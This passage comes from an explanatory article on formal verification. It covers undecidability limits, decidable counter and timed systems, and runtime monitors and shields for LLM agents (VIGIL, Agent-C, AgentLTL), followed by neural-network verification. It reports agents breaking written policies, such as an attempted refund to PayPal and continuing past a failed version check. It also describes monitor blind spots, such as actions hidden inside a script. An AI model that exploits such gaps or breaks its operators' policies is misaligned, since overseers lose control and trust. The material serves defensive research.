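| Any of these, within the first T steps | Yes | Yes, at a worst-case cost of about T |

Two programs show why neither compliance with confidentiality nor violation of it can always be certified. The first runs a computation M and then publishes the secret, so it complies exactly when M never halts. The second publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs M first and publishes 0 only if M halts, so it violates confidentiality exactly when M never halts. A complete set of certificates for either compliance or violation would therefore confirm non-halting for every computation that never halts, which is impossible.

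For similar reasons, no checker can decide whether every program satisfies a response rule, which requires each request to be answered eventually. A program that runs M before answering complies exactly when M halts. Another program can respond to request number n by running M for n steps and answering only if M has not halted by then. It complies exactly when M never halts.

Pérez-Acle also proves that certificates can cover a category of programs exactly when a finite record of visible events is enough to show that a program belongs to it, and a machine can list the records that do. "The program writes to the audit log before it makes any payment" meets this condition if it means that the program must actually write to the log, because nothing that happens after the write can undo it. "The program never overspends" does not, because the next payment might break the limit.

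#### The safe program that a rulebook omits

For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches all possible certificates for one that the rulebook would accept as evidence that the program is safe. If it finds one, it performs the forbidden operation. A sound rulebook can't accept such a certificate, because the program would eventually find it and would therefore be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but has no certificate.

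If the code that checks certificates is n bits long, this program is n bits plus a constant, which can exceed n. In the preprint's tests, four checkers had between 64 and 409 characters, and the rest of the program added about 940. Adding a rule that permits this program doesn't solve the problem, because the new rulebook omits another program.

The preprint claims the same result for confidentiality and response, but its proof for programs that always answer has a gap. The program is supposed to answer if no certificate exists, but in that case its search for one never ends. A simple repair is to have the program check only the first n possible certificates on request number n.

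#### What a time limit changes

If a rule covers only the first T steps, a gatekeeper can decide it by running the program for T steps in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The preprint's budget theorem shows that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program could run the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then perform the forbidden operation if the verdict is "permitted" and do nothing if it is "forbidden". If the gatekeeper were much faster, the program would have enough of its T steps left to act on the verdict and make it wrong.

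A finite question may still be impractical to answer. With T = 2⁶⁴, a sandbox that runs a billion steps per second would need almost 600 years. A faster gatekeeper has to leave some programs undecided or make mistakes.

#### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper rarely has to permit every safe program. It may be enough to permit every program users need and no forbidden ones. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when some decidable set contains all the needed programs and no forbidden ones. For example, it could permit only programs whose code never mentions the forbidden operation.

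Such a simple list can exclude many safe models. It permitted 71.9 percent of the safe deterministic models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. A better analysis would permit more, since these models are finite and a computer can classify every one exactly.

#### How often the problem occurs

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions and found that 1.6 percent were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2 percent of those with 24. A 32-step test missed 0.2 percent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

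Longer tests for confidentiality still rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of compliant programs, depending on program length. In the cases examined, both secret values led to the same endless output but at different speeds, so the two outputs differed no matter when the test stopped.

Eight gatekeepers each had to check a program built from their own code and written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the program's code for the forbidden operation.

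The low error rates on random programs probably understate the problem for real software. The error counts exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine, and these may be the hardest to judge. Real programs also contain delays that are rare in short random ones. A 128-step test would miss the payment agent's memory fault, which appears only after 1,000 messages.

Much of the mathematics in the preprint is classical. The limits come from Turing and later extensions of Rice's theorem, and the self-referring programs come from a theorem by Stephen Kleene. The budget argument comes from a standard proof that computers can solve more problems when given more time. The version of the halting argument with a harmful action comes from a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. Pérez-Acle presents four formulations as new: the comparison of the three requirements, the size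 of the omitted program, the budget theorem for gatekeepers, and the conditions for a useful permitted list.

### Infinite systems that a checker can decide

Some restricted kinds of infinite-state system allow a checker that always finishes with the right answer. In the table, PSPACE means the checker needs memory polynomial in the size of the system's description, and EXPSPACE means it needs exponential memory. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class.

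| System | What can be unbounded | Cost in the worst case | A change that makes it undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite system, described by its variables | Nothing | PSPACE-complete | Two unlimited counters with zero tests |
| Pushdown system | One stack of procedure calls | Polynomial time | A second stack |
| Petri net, "at least these counts" (coverability) | Counters without zero tests | EXPSPACE-complete | Zero tests |
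| Petri net, "exactly these counts" (reachability) | Counters without zero tests | Ackermann-complete | Zero tests |
| Well-structured system, coverability | Data with a suitable ordering | Varies, and can reach Ackermann or higher | Steps that only smaller states can take |
| Timed automaton | Clocks | PSPACE-complete | One clock that can pause |
| Initialised rectangular hybrid automaton | Quantities that change at rates within fixed limits | PSPACE-complete | Keeping a quantity's value when its rate limits change |

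A *Petri net* can be described as a system with finitely many modes and some nonnegative counters. Each step adds or subtracts fixed amounts and can happen only if no counter would fall below 0. A step can therefore require a counter to be at least 1, but it can't require a counter to be 0.

### A backward search on two counters

Suppose any number of copies of the payment agent share the limit of 100. If two copies check the guard at the same moment, each may find that 60 is available and reserve it. A lock prevents this by letting only one copy pay at a time. Let w be the number of copies waiting and b the number busy paying. At the start, the lock is free and both counters are 0.

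| Step | Lock before | Lock after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| join | free or taken | unchanged | adds 1 to w |
| enter | free | taken | subtracts 1 from w and adds 1 to b |
| leave | taken | free | subtracts 1 from b |

The rule is that b never reaches 2. Checking it is a *coverability* problem, which means deciding whether the system can reach a state with at least certain counts. The checker starts with the states that break the rule and works backwards to find all the states that can lead to them. Extra copies never block a step, so if a state can lead to a violation, so can any state with the same mode and larger counters. The checker therefore only needs to store the smallest states. In the next table, free(1, 1) means that the lock is free and that w and b are each at least 1.

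| Round | New entries | Why they lead to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | free(0, 2) and taken(0, 2) | Two copies are already paying |
| 1 | free(1, 1) | enter leads to taken(0, 2) |
| 2 | free(0, 1) | join leads to free(1, 1) |
| 3 | none | Earlier entries include every state from which a step leads to free(0, 1) |

The search is complete and no entry contains the starting state, so the rule holds for any number of copies. The states outside the entries are those where b = 0 if the lock is free and b ≤ 1 if it is taken. This condition is an inductive invariant, which the checker found without guessing.

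If we add a timeout that frees the lock while a copy is still paying, the search continues from free(0, 1) to taken(0, 1), then free(1, 0), and finally free(0, 0), which includes the starting state. Following these steps forwards gives the violation: join, enter, timeout, join, enter.

Dickson's lemma guarantees that the search ends. With two counters, if a mode has the entry (3, 5), any later entry for that mode must have a first number below 3 or a second number below 5, since otherwise (3, 5) would already include it. If a mode had infinitely many new entries, infinitely many of them would share the same value in one position. The number in the other position would then have to decrease forever, which is impossible.

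The search can still take an extremely long time. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (Künnemann, Mazowiecki and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a violation exists, a run of at most about n^(2^(cd)) steps leads to one, where n is the size of the system, d is the number of counters and c is a constant. Richard Lipton showed in 1976 that some systems need runs of roughly this length. But Künnemann and colleagues note that many tools based on backward search work well in practice, partly because SMT solvers help them discard irrelevant states.

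Asking for exact counts is much harder. "Can the system reach a state with exactly one copy busy and none waiting?" is a *reachability* question, which amounts to allowing one zero test per counter at the end. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that reachability is decidable, but its complexity remained open for decades. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2021) settled it with a lower bound matching the upper bound from *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019).

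The Ackermann function grows faster than any function that a fixed number of nested loops with preset limits can compute. In the version Czerwiński and Orlikowski use, its value at 4 is a tower of 65,536 twos, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on. Engineers should therefore state a rule as "at least" instead of "exactly" when they can.

### From counters to queues and clocks

The backward search relies on two properties. Larger states can do whatever smaller ones can, and every infinite sequence of states contains a state at least as large as an earlier one. A system with both properties is *well-structured*. *Well Behaved Transition Systems* (2016) traces the concept to 1987 and the general backward algorithm to 1996, although André Arnold and Michel Latteux had used the algorithm on a kind of Petri net in a French paper from the late 1970s.

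*The Power of Well-Structured Systems* (2014) lists unreliable message channels as an example of a well-structured system. If a queue can lose messages at any time, a longer queue can always shrink to a shorter one and then behave like it. Coverability is decidable for these channels, but undecidable for reliable ones. Adding zero tests to a Petri net means that larger states can no longer always imitate smaller ones, because a state with x = 0 can take a step that a state with x = 1 cannot.

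*Timed automata* are finite systems with clocks that all run at the same speed. A rule might require the agent to cancel a reservation if it has not committed within 20 seconds. Clock values are continuous, but if guards compare them only with whole numbers, a checker can group them into finitely many regions that behave alike. *Reachability in timed automata* (Srivathsan, 2022) reports that three decades of research have produced industry-strength tools, although reachability is PSPACE-complete.

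*Hybrid automata* add physical quantities. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, describe a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They prove that a checker can decide such systems if no guard compares quantities with different rate limits and each quantity gets a new value whenever its limits change. They call a system that meets the second condition *initialised*.

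Real tanks violate the reset condition, because the water level stays the same when the valve moves. This matters because Henzinger and colleagues also prove that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and keep its value, makes timed automata undecidable. Their proof uses such a system to simulate a two-counter machine. Many control systems fall outside the decidable class, so engineers must use over-approximations or accept a checker that may not finish.

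### Any number of identical processes

The lock example covered any number of agents because the copies were interchangeable, so only their numbers mattered. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that whether a rule holds for every number of processes is undecidable in general. According to *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024), this is true even if each process has only finitely many states. A row of processes can act as a Turing machine's tape, with each process storing one cell. A rule that forbids the simulated machine to halt then holds for every number of processes exactly when the machine never halts.

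Some kinds of system have a *cutoff*, a number of processes such that the rule holds for all larger numbers if and only if it holds for that one. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) gives a cutoff of 2k for certain rules about k processes that pass a token around a ring. For a rule about two processes, such as "two processes never pay at the same time", checking a ring of four proves it for every larger ring.

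Without a proven cutoff, checking a system with only a few processes can miss behavior that appears with more. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) describes a system in which a process can reach a particular state only if there are at least 16 processes. For broadcast protocols, where one process can send a message to all the others, cutoffs can be too large to use.

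Allowing an unlimited number of processes can make the problem easier. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (Horn and Sangnier, 2020) cites a type of network for which verification is PSPACE-complete when the number of processes is fixed, but in NP when it must cover every number of processes. In the second case, the checker can add as many processes as it needs to build a violation, so it doesn't have to track whether any are left.

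### Does undecidability make verification hopeless?

Software can still be verified, because these theorems rule out only a single method that works for every program, and a designer needs a proof for just one. The payment agent's program is written in a general-purpose language for which the safety question is undecidable, but a four-line table was enough to prove that it stays within its limit in runs of any length. Designers can also choose programs that are easy to verify, as Amazon did when it left general loops out of Cedar.

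*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al.) draws a stronger conclusion than the halting argument supports. The argument rules out a containment method that correctly classifies every program an AI might write, but not one that rejects every program it can't prove safe. An AI could write programs that defeat the analysis, but a sound method would not let them run.

The Linux kernel already works this way. Its verifier for eBPF, a system that lets users add small programs to the kernel, accepts only programs it can prove safe, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite a safe program until the verifier accepts it. With *proof-carrying code*, the program's author supplies the proof and the system that runs it only has to check it, so the author does the harder work of finding the proof.

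Decidability is also a poor guide to whether a tool will solve a problem in practice. Zelkova's solvers timed out on a small decidable question about text patterns, while tools for Petri nets often succeed despite the enormous worst-case complexity. For a particular system, whether someone can find a simple invariant usually matters more.

A gatekeeper that rejects every unproved program also rejects useful agents that depend on code nobody can analyse. It can instead let such a program run and block a forbidden action just before it happens, which doesn't require predicting what the program will do later.

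## Checking an agent's actions while it runs

A *monitor* is a trusted program that watches a running system and can block an action before it takes effect. It doesn't have to cover infinitely many states, because it checks only what the agent has done so far and the next action the agent proposes. One example is the agent that overspends only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Nobody knows whether that agent is safe, but a monitor can hold it to its limit either way by keeping its own totals and blocking any commit that would bring s above 100.

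### One trace and one proposed action

An agent may pay an invoice only after someone has approved it. This rule contains two quantifiers: for every payment, there exists an earlier approval of the same invoice. In a proof, the quantifiers range over an unlimited number of events, because the proof has to cover every run. A monitor evaluates them over the finite list of events recorded so far.

Suppose the trace is approve(7), message, approve(9), and the agent proposes pay(8). The condition "there exists an earlier approval of invoice 8" becomes "7 = 8 or 9 = 8", which is false, so the monitor blocks the payment. The formula has no quantifiers and all its values are known, so a solver always reaches an answer.

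However, the monitor can't show in advance whether the agent will try to break the rule or whether it will finish its task. It also works only if it detects every relevant action, can stop the action in time and runs where the agent can't change or bypass it.

### What blocking can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a system and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Stopping a run rules out every way it could have continued, so it is justified only if every continuation would have broken the rule. A safety property is a rule for which every violation reaches a point where no continuation can satisfy the rule.

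Blocking actions cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, because no single action breaks the rule. If the agent keeps sending messages instead of settling a reservation, blocking the messages would not force it to settle the reservation.

A monitor that can only block actions can't enforce every safety property. Suppose the agent must settle every reservation within 20 seconds. The monitor can't stop time from passing, so it would have to cancel an unsettled reservation itself before the deadline. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can insert actions, such as this cancellation, or suppress them.

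A monitor can also report on a rule that it can't enforce. A rule is *monitorable* if every finite trace can be extended to a point where later actions can't change whether the run obeys the rule. "The agent eventually gets a confirmation" is monitorable because, once a confirmation arrives, the run has obeyed the rule. "The agent eventually settles every reservation" is not monitorable, because the agent can always make another reservation and later settle it or leave it open. If the agent's session ends, a monitor can still check then whether any reservation is open.

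### How VIGIL checks a tool call

VIGIL, the monitor built by Li and colleagues, applies this approach to the written rules that come with agent skills. In the dashcam example from the first section, an agent used an estimate of the camera's motion without validating it. VIGIL handles the case in four steps:

1. It converts each tool call into an event that records the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded and part of its output. Reading a file produces the same kind of event whether the agent uses a shell command or a dedicated tool. In the dashcam run, event 3 outputs the motion estimate M, and event 5 uses M to adjust a video frame.
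2. A language model translates the written policy into formal statements, using only names and values that occur in the trace. Ordinary code rejects any statement that uses others. The relevant statement here is that a step may use an estimate x only if an earlier step validated the same x. For event 5, this becomes "event 1 validated M, or event 2 did, or event 3 did, or event 4 did".
3. The solver Z3 receives the facts of the trace together with this condition. None of the four events validated M, so the result is "unsatisfiable". Here this means that the call breaks the rule, because the formula contains the rule itself and not its negation.
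4. VIGIL blocks the call. The unsatisfiable core contains the condition on event 5, which identifies the call at fault. The surrounding software can then stop the agent, ask the user or return to an earlier checkpoint so that the agent can try another plan.

This check works because of the variable x. The agent validated its final output, which would have satisfied a rule that required only "some validation". VIGIL runs one solver query for each statement in the policy, and it evaluates statements that require a later action at the end of the run.

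The third step treats anything missing from the trace as something that did not happen. This is correct only if the record is complete.

### Where VIGIL goes wrong

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded agent runs that they had labelled by hand, 72 with violations and 80 without. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two monitors that mainly check the proposed call, and with a language model that read the whole trace.

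| Method | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL found 95.8 percent of the violations, and 89.6 percent of its alerts were correct. Its advantage over the language model depends on rules that involve several steps. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL found 298 violations and the language model found 297, with nearly the same number of false alarms.

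Li and colleagues trace VIGIL's errors to the first two steps, not to the solver. The missed violations involve actions that never become events. In one case, the agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required a check between the two actions, but both happened inside the script, so VIGIL recorded only one call. The false alarms come from errors in translating the policy. One policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model's translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

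A further experiment supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues kept the same solver but removed the part that extracts arguments such as file names from commands, the share of violations found fell from 95.8 to 63.9 percent.

The test set probably makes VIGIL look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues discarded runs whose traces lacked the evidence needed to judge them. A monitor that depends on the trace is weakest on those runs.

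They then ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if its command-line program was older than a certain version, but the agent continued after the version check failed. In another, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors. The agents and skills were real, but the researchers replaced external programs with stand-ins that only logged each call, so the study doesn't show how well agents recover after an action is blocked. It also doesn't measure how many violations VIGIL missed.

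Checking a trace took 4.38 seconds on average, of which the language model's translation took 4.05 seconds and the solver 0.27. Li and colleagues call the overhead "effectively free", but they measured it once per trace, and a live monitor has to run the solver before every call. Operators could save most of this time by translating each skill's policy once and reusing the result.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

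*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that intervenes earlier, while the language model is still producing the call. The model generates the tool's name and then each argument. Once the call is complete, Z3 checks whether the trace with this call added can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call, goes back to the point just before the tool's name and samples again. This requires the model's probabilities for each possible next word. Commercial providers don't expose all of these, so with their models Agent-C has to request an entirely new response.

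One rule requires a shop's agent to identify a customer before it reads an order. Agent-C also looks up facts that the trace may not contain, such as who placed the order and how they paid. In one test, a customer insists on a refund to a PayPal account, although the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions and still tried to send the money to PayPal, but Agent-C blocked the attempt.

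Unlike VIGIL, Agent-C checks whether some continuation of the trace could obey the rules. Opening a file is allowed under the rule "close every file you open", because the agent can still close it. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. Agent-C can detect the broken obligation but can't make the agent fulfil it.

Checking all possible continuations reintroduces quantifiers into the formula, so the solver may fail to determine whether it is satisfiable. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver returns "satisfiable", so this failure can block a harmless call but can't let a forbidden one through.

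Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates 115 customer service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. In the table, a task counts as a "success" only if the agent completed it without breaking the policy.

| Model and tasks | Runs that obeyed the policy, without and with Agent-C | Success, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
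| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

Success rose in every row, but we can't tell from this measure how many tasks blocking prevents. A task completed by breaking a rule already counted as a failure, so blocking it doesn't lower the score. The conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives the same compliance figures but lower overall success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, success with Agent-C is 69.3 percent instead of 75.2, although the improvement is about the same.

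With Qwen3-32B, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333. Going back a few words takes less work than starting again. On the shop tasks, a smaller Qwen model produced about 360 tokens per response with this method and about 600 without it. It also completed more tasks with the method.

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses a simpler design. A language model helps people translate the policy into conditions on each tool's arguments and on the information available to the agent. Z3 checks these conditions before every call and blocks the call if they fail. Winston and colleagues also tested their design on τ-bench and report fewer policy violations with about the same overall accuracy.

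### What 100 percent compliance measures

Kamath and colleagues analysed each finished trace against the written policies of the shop and the airline, but they had translated those policies into Agent-C's rules by hand. A perfect compliance score means only that the recorded tool calls followed the rules. The rules could still be incomplete, and the agent could still have told the customer something untrue.

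The limitation is clearer in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which reports a perfect score for another system. *Soteria* defines a violation as breaking one of the formulas that the monitor enforces, so any monitor that works correctly should score 100 percent. The score is evidence that the program has no serious bugs, but little evidence that the formulas match the policy. The researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. Before those corrections, the system could have scored 100 percent and still broken the written policy.

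### When blocking makes things worse

When a monitor blocks an agent's action, the agent may choose a better one, repeat the same mistake or give up. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) measured how much the monitor's response affects what the agent does next. Their system checks each proposed tool call against temporal rules, but waits until the end of the run to check rules that require a later action. They tested seven language models on 12 types of workflow, such as processing every item in a list, with up to 50 required tool calls.

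The study compared two responses to rule violations. The first blocks a forbidden call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. The second is stricter and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Compliance in this study is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, so the scores aren't comparable with the percentages for Agent-C.

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 0.60 to 0.87, and Gemma-4-31B from 0.79 to 0.96. The share of correct final answers rose by about two percentage points on average. Two models that already had high scores got slightly worse.

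Ending the run was much less effective. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell to 0.53 and Kimi-K2.6's fell from 0.83 to 0.72, both below their scores with no monitor. Elkoussy and Perez write that this was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in their published scores it was the worst for three. A run that stops early can't complete the remaining required steps, so preventing one violation can cause several others.

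Stopping an agent can also do harm outside the benchmark. If a monitor stops the payment agent between reserve(60) and commit, p stays at 60, and only 40 of the limit is left until someone cancels the reservation. Elkoussy and Perez warn that interrupting a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They suggest that the right response may be to undo earlier steps or ask a person.

### Verifying a plan before the first action

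He and colleagues reduce this problem by having the agent write a plan before it calls any tools. The plan is a small transition system. Its states are stages of the task, its steps are tool calls, and guards determine which step comes next. Dafny, a program verifier that uses an SMT solver, then checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that at every stage some guard is true so the plan can't get stuck, and that every path to the end obeys the policy.

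In one example, an agent plans to look up an airline reservation, check that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and cancel it. The policy also requires the agent to check that none of the flights has departed. The verifier finds the missing check before the agent acts, and the language model revises the plan.

A plan can also cover rules that a monitor can't enforce by blocking. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, the verifier can require this on every path that completes the task. But the agent may not follow its plan, so a monitor still checks each call. When the monitor blocks a call, it shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan.

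The monitor was necessary for full compliance in these tests. On airline tasks with verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed the policy in 80 percent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 58 percent. Both reached 100 percent with the monitor.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of airline tasks completed without a violation rose from 52 to 88 percent. The average cost per task rose from $0.32 to $0.80 because the agent writes a new plan after each customer message. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with files and documents, the share completed without a violation rose from 11.6 to 18.6 percent, and the cost fell by more than half. But without safeguards, the same model completed 30.2 percent of those tasks, including runs that broke a rule. An operator who adds the system therefore gets more compliant work but fewer completed tasks overall.

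The checks also assume that tools behave as described. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, the system stops the run, because the proof about the plan no longer applies.

### Shields: keeping a safe action available

An agent can sometimes reach a state that obeys the rule but makes a later violation unavoidable. A monitor that checks only whether the next action breaks the rule will let the agent enter such a state. Agent-C's check doesn't fully solve this, because the compliant continuation it finds may depend on events the agent doesn't control.

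Suppose the payment agent has a subscription, and after each of the agent's actions the supplier collects 10 directly. Neither the agent nor the monitor can block these charges. The agent can cancel the subscription by giving notice, but the supplier still collects three more charges, starting with the one immediately after the notice. In this example the agent makes no other payments, so it can only wait or give notice.

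If the agent waits when s = 70, the next charge brings s to 80. A simple monitor allows this because 80 is within the limit of 100. But from 80, s will reach 110 even if the agent gives notice immediately, so the agent had to give notice at 70.

A *shield* is a monitor that prevents this by keeping the system inside a set of states from which the agent can always continue safely. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. One way to compute the set is to start with every state that obeys the rule and repeatedly remove those from which the agent can't be sure of staying in the set:

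- W₀ contains every state that obeys the rule.
- Wᵢ₊₁ contains each state in Wᵢ where the agent has at least one action whose possible outcomes are all in Wᵢ.

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is a *fixed point*. Every state in it has an action that keeps the system in the set, whatever the supplier or anyone else does. The table shows the largest value of s that remains in each round.

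| Round | No notice given | Notice given, two charges left | Notice given, one charge left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Round 4 changes nothing, so the calculation ends. Before the agent gives notice, the shield lets it wait only if s will be at most 70 after the next charge, which means s must be at most 60 now. If s is above 60 but at most 70, the shield requires the agent to give notice.

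Stopping the calculation early would be unsafe. After round 1, the set still contains states with s = 90 and no notice given, so a shield based on it would let the agent wait at s = 80 and would then be unable to prevent overspending.

The calculation always ends if there are finitely many states, because each round either removes a state or is the last, but it may run forever if there are infinitely many. Suppose that s can be any integer, including negative ones if the supplier gives credit, and that the agent can't cancel the subscription. The limit then falls from 100 to 90, then 80, and keeps falling past zero without end. No state is safe, because any credit eventually runs out, but the calculation never reaches that result.

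A method resembling proof by induction avoids the endless calculation. An engineer or a program proposes a set of states, and a solver checks that every state in it obeys the rule and has an action that keeps the system in the set. The set doesn't have to be the largest possible. In the original example, the engineer could require notice by s = 50 while keeping the limits of 80 and 90 for the charges that follow. A shield based on this set is safe, but it makes the agent cancel earlier than necessary. For vehicles and other physical systems, engineers can get such a set from a proof about how the system moves.

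Researchers have also built shields for temporal rules over numbers. A method by Andoni Rodríguez, Guy Katz and colleagues replaces each comparison, such as a ≤ 50, with a true-or-false variable and adds conditions that exclude impossible combinations. A tool can then compute the shield as it would for a finite system, and a solver finds numbers that match the chosen combination. This works when a rule compares values at the same moment. The spending limit, however, depends on a total that carries over from one step to the next. With unlimited totals of this kind, the problem is undecidable in general, because the totals can act as the counters of a two-counter machine.

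## Verifying a neural network over a range of inputs

Engineers can monitor a model without analysing how it works if ordinary code can check each of its outputs, as the payment agent's guard checks amounts. But no simple guard can tell whether a camera image shows a stop sign, so engineers have to analyse the network itself to guarantee anything about its answer.

Verifying a neural network usually means checking a conditional safety rule, which says that if the input x is in some region, the output y must meet a certain condition. The region contains infinitely many inputs when x consists of real numbers. For an image classifier, the rule might be that the answer stays "stop sign" as long as no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Rules like this express *local robustness*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition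 (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe another example from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. If the sensor readings are within given ranges, the estimate must also be within a given range.

Most of these networks compute their output in a fixed number of steps and keep no memory, so a single formula can describe the whole calculation and the proof needs no invariant. The size of that formula makes the proof difficult.

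### Why the problem is NP-complete

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and applies a simple function to z. The most common function in verification is *ReLU* ("rectified linear unit"), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For an SMT solver, a unit with output r becomes a choice between two cases:

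(z ≥ 0 and r = z) or (z < 0 and r = 0)

To look for a violation, an engineer joins the input region, the network and the negated condition with "and", as with a program. Each unit in the network adds an "or" between two cases, and everything else is linear real arithmetic, so the question is decidable. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases.

If someone supplies the right combination, only linear inequalities joined by "and" remain, and a computer can solve those in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, because a network can encode a logical formula. Inputs between 0 and 1 stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which returns 0 if the condition is true and 1 if it is false. The sum of these units is the number of false conditions.

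The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. To exclude these, for each input x the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula can be true exactly when some input makes both the count and all of these checks 0. A method that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

Ladner and colleagues report that the competition uses 100 networks built on this principle to test the verifiers. Half of the formulas can be true, and the organisers know in advance which ones.

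### A network small enough to check by hand

Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1, with the rule y ≤ 1.5. The network computes the distance of x from 0, so y never exceeds 1 and the rule is true. Three methods try to prove it:

- **Interval bounds** give each unit a separate range. Both units return values from 0 to 1, so y could be as high as 2, and the proof fails. The first unit returns 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, but the intervals lose this connection.
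- **Linear relaxation** replaces each unit with a straight line that lies on or above it. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). This gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add these, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the rule.
- **Splitting** treats the two signs of x separately. If x ≥ 0, the second unit returns 0 and y = x. If x < 0, the first returns 0 and y = −x. Either way, y is at most 1.

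Linear relaxation needs only one calculation here, while splitting needs two. Splitting every unit in a large network would take far too long, but relaxation alone is often too imprecise. The best tools therefore use relaxation first and split units only where they need more precision.

### How α,β-CROWN combines lines and splits

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, works this way. It starts at the output and moves back through the layers, replacing each ReLU with a line. This is *bound propagation*. At the end, a single linear expression in the inputs limits the output, and its maximum is easy to find if each input has its own range. If a unit's total z can't change sign within the region, its ReLU is already a straight line and needs no approximation. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, so it runs quickly on graphics processors (GPUs).

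The α in the name is the adjustable slope of a line below a ReLU. It can take any value from 0 to 1, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz for every such α. Suppose the network is y = 1 + x − 2·ReLU(x), again with x between −1 and 1. The ReLU is subtracted, so an upper limit on y requires a line below it, which gives y ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)x. With α = 0 or α = 1, the limit is 2. With α = 1/2, x disappears and the limit is 1, the true maximum. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct limit, but some give a more precise one. The tool improves its slopes by gradient ascent, which makes small repeated adjustments similar to those used in training.

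Even the best linear bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a rule that holds. For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), the true maximum is 0, but the best linear upper bound only shows that y ≤ 0.5. To prove y ≤ 0.25, the tool has to split the input range at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, then y = −x, and if x < 0, then y = 0, so y ≤ 0.25 in both cases.

| Network, with x from −1 to 1 | True maximum | Interval bounds | Best lines | Lines after a split |
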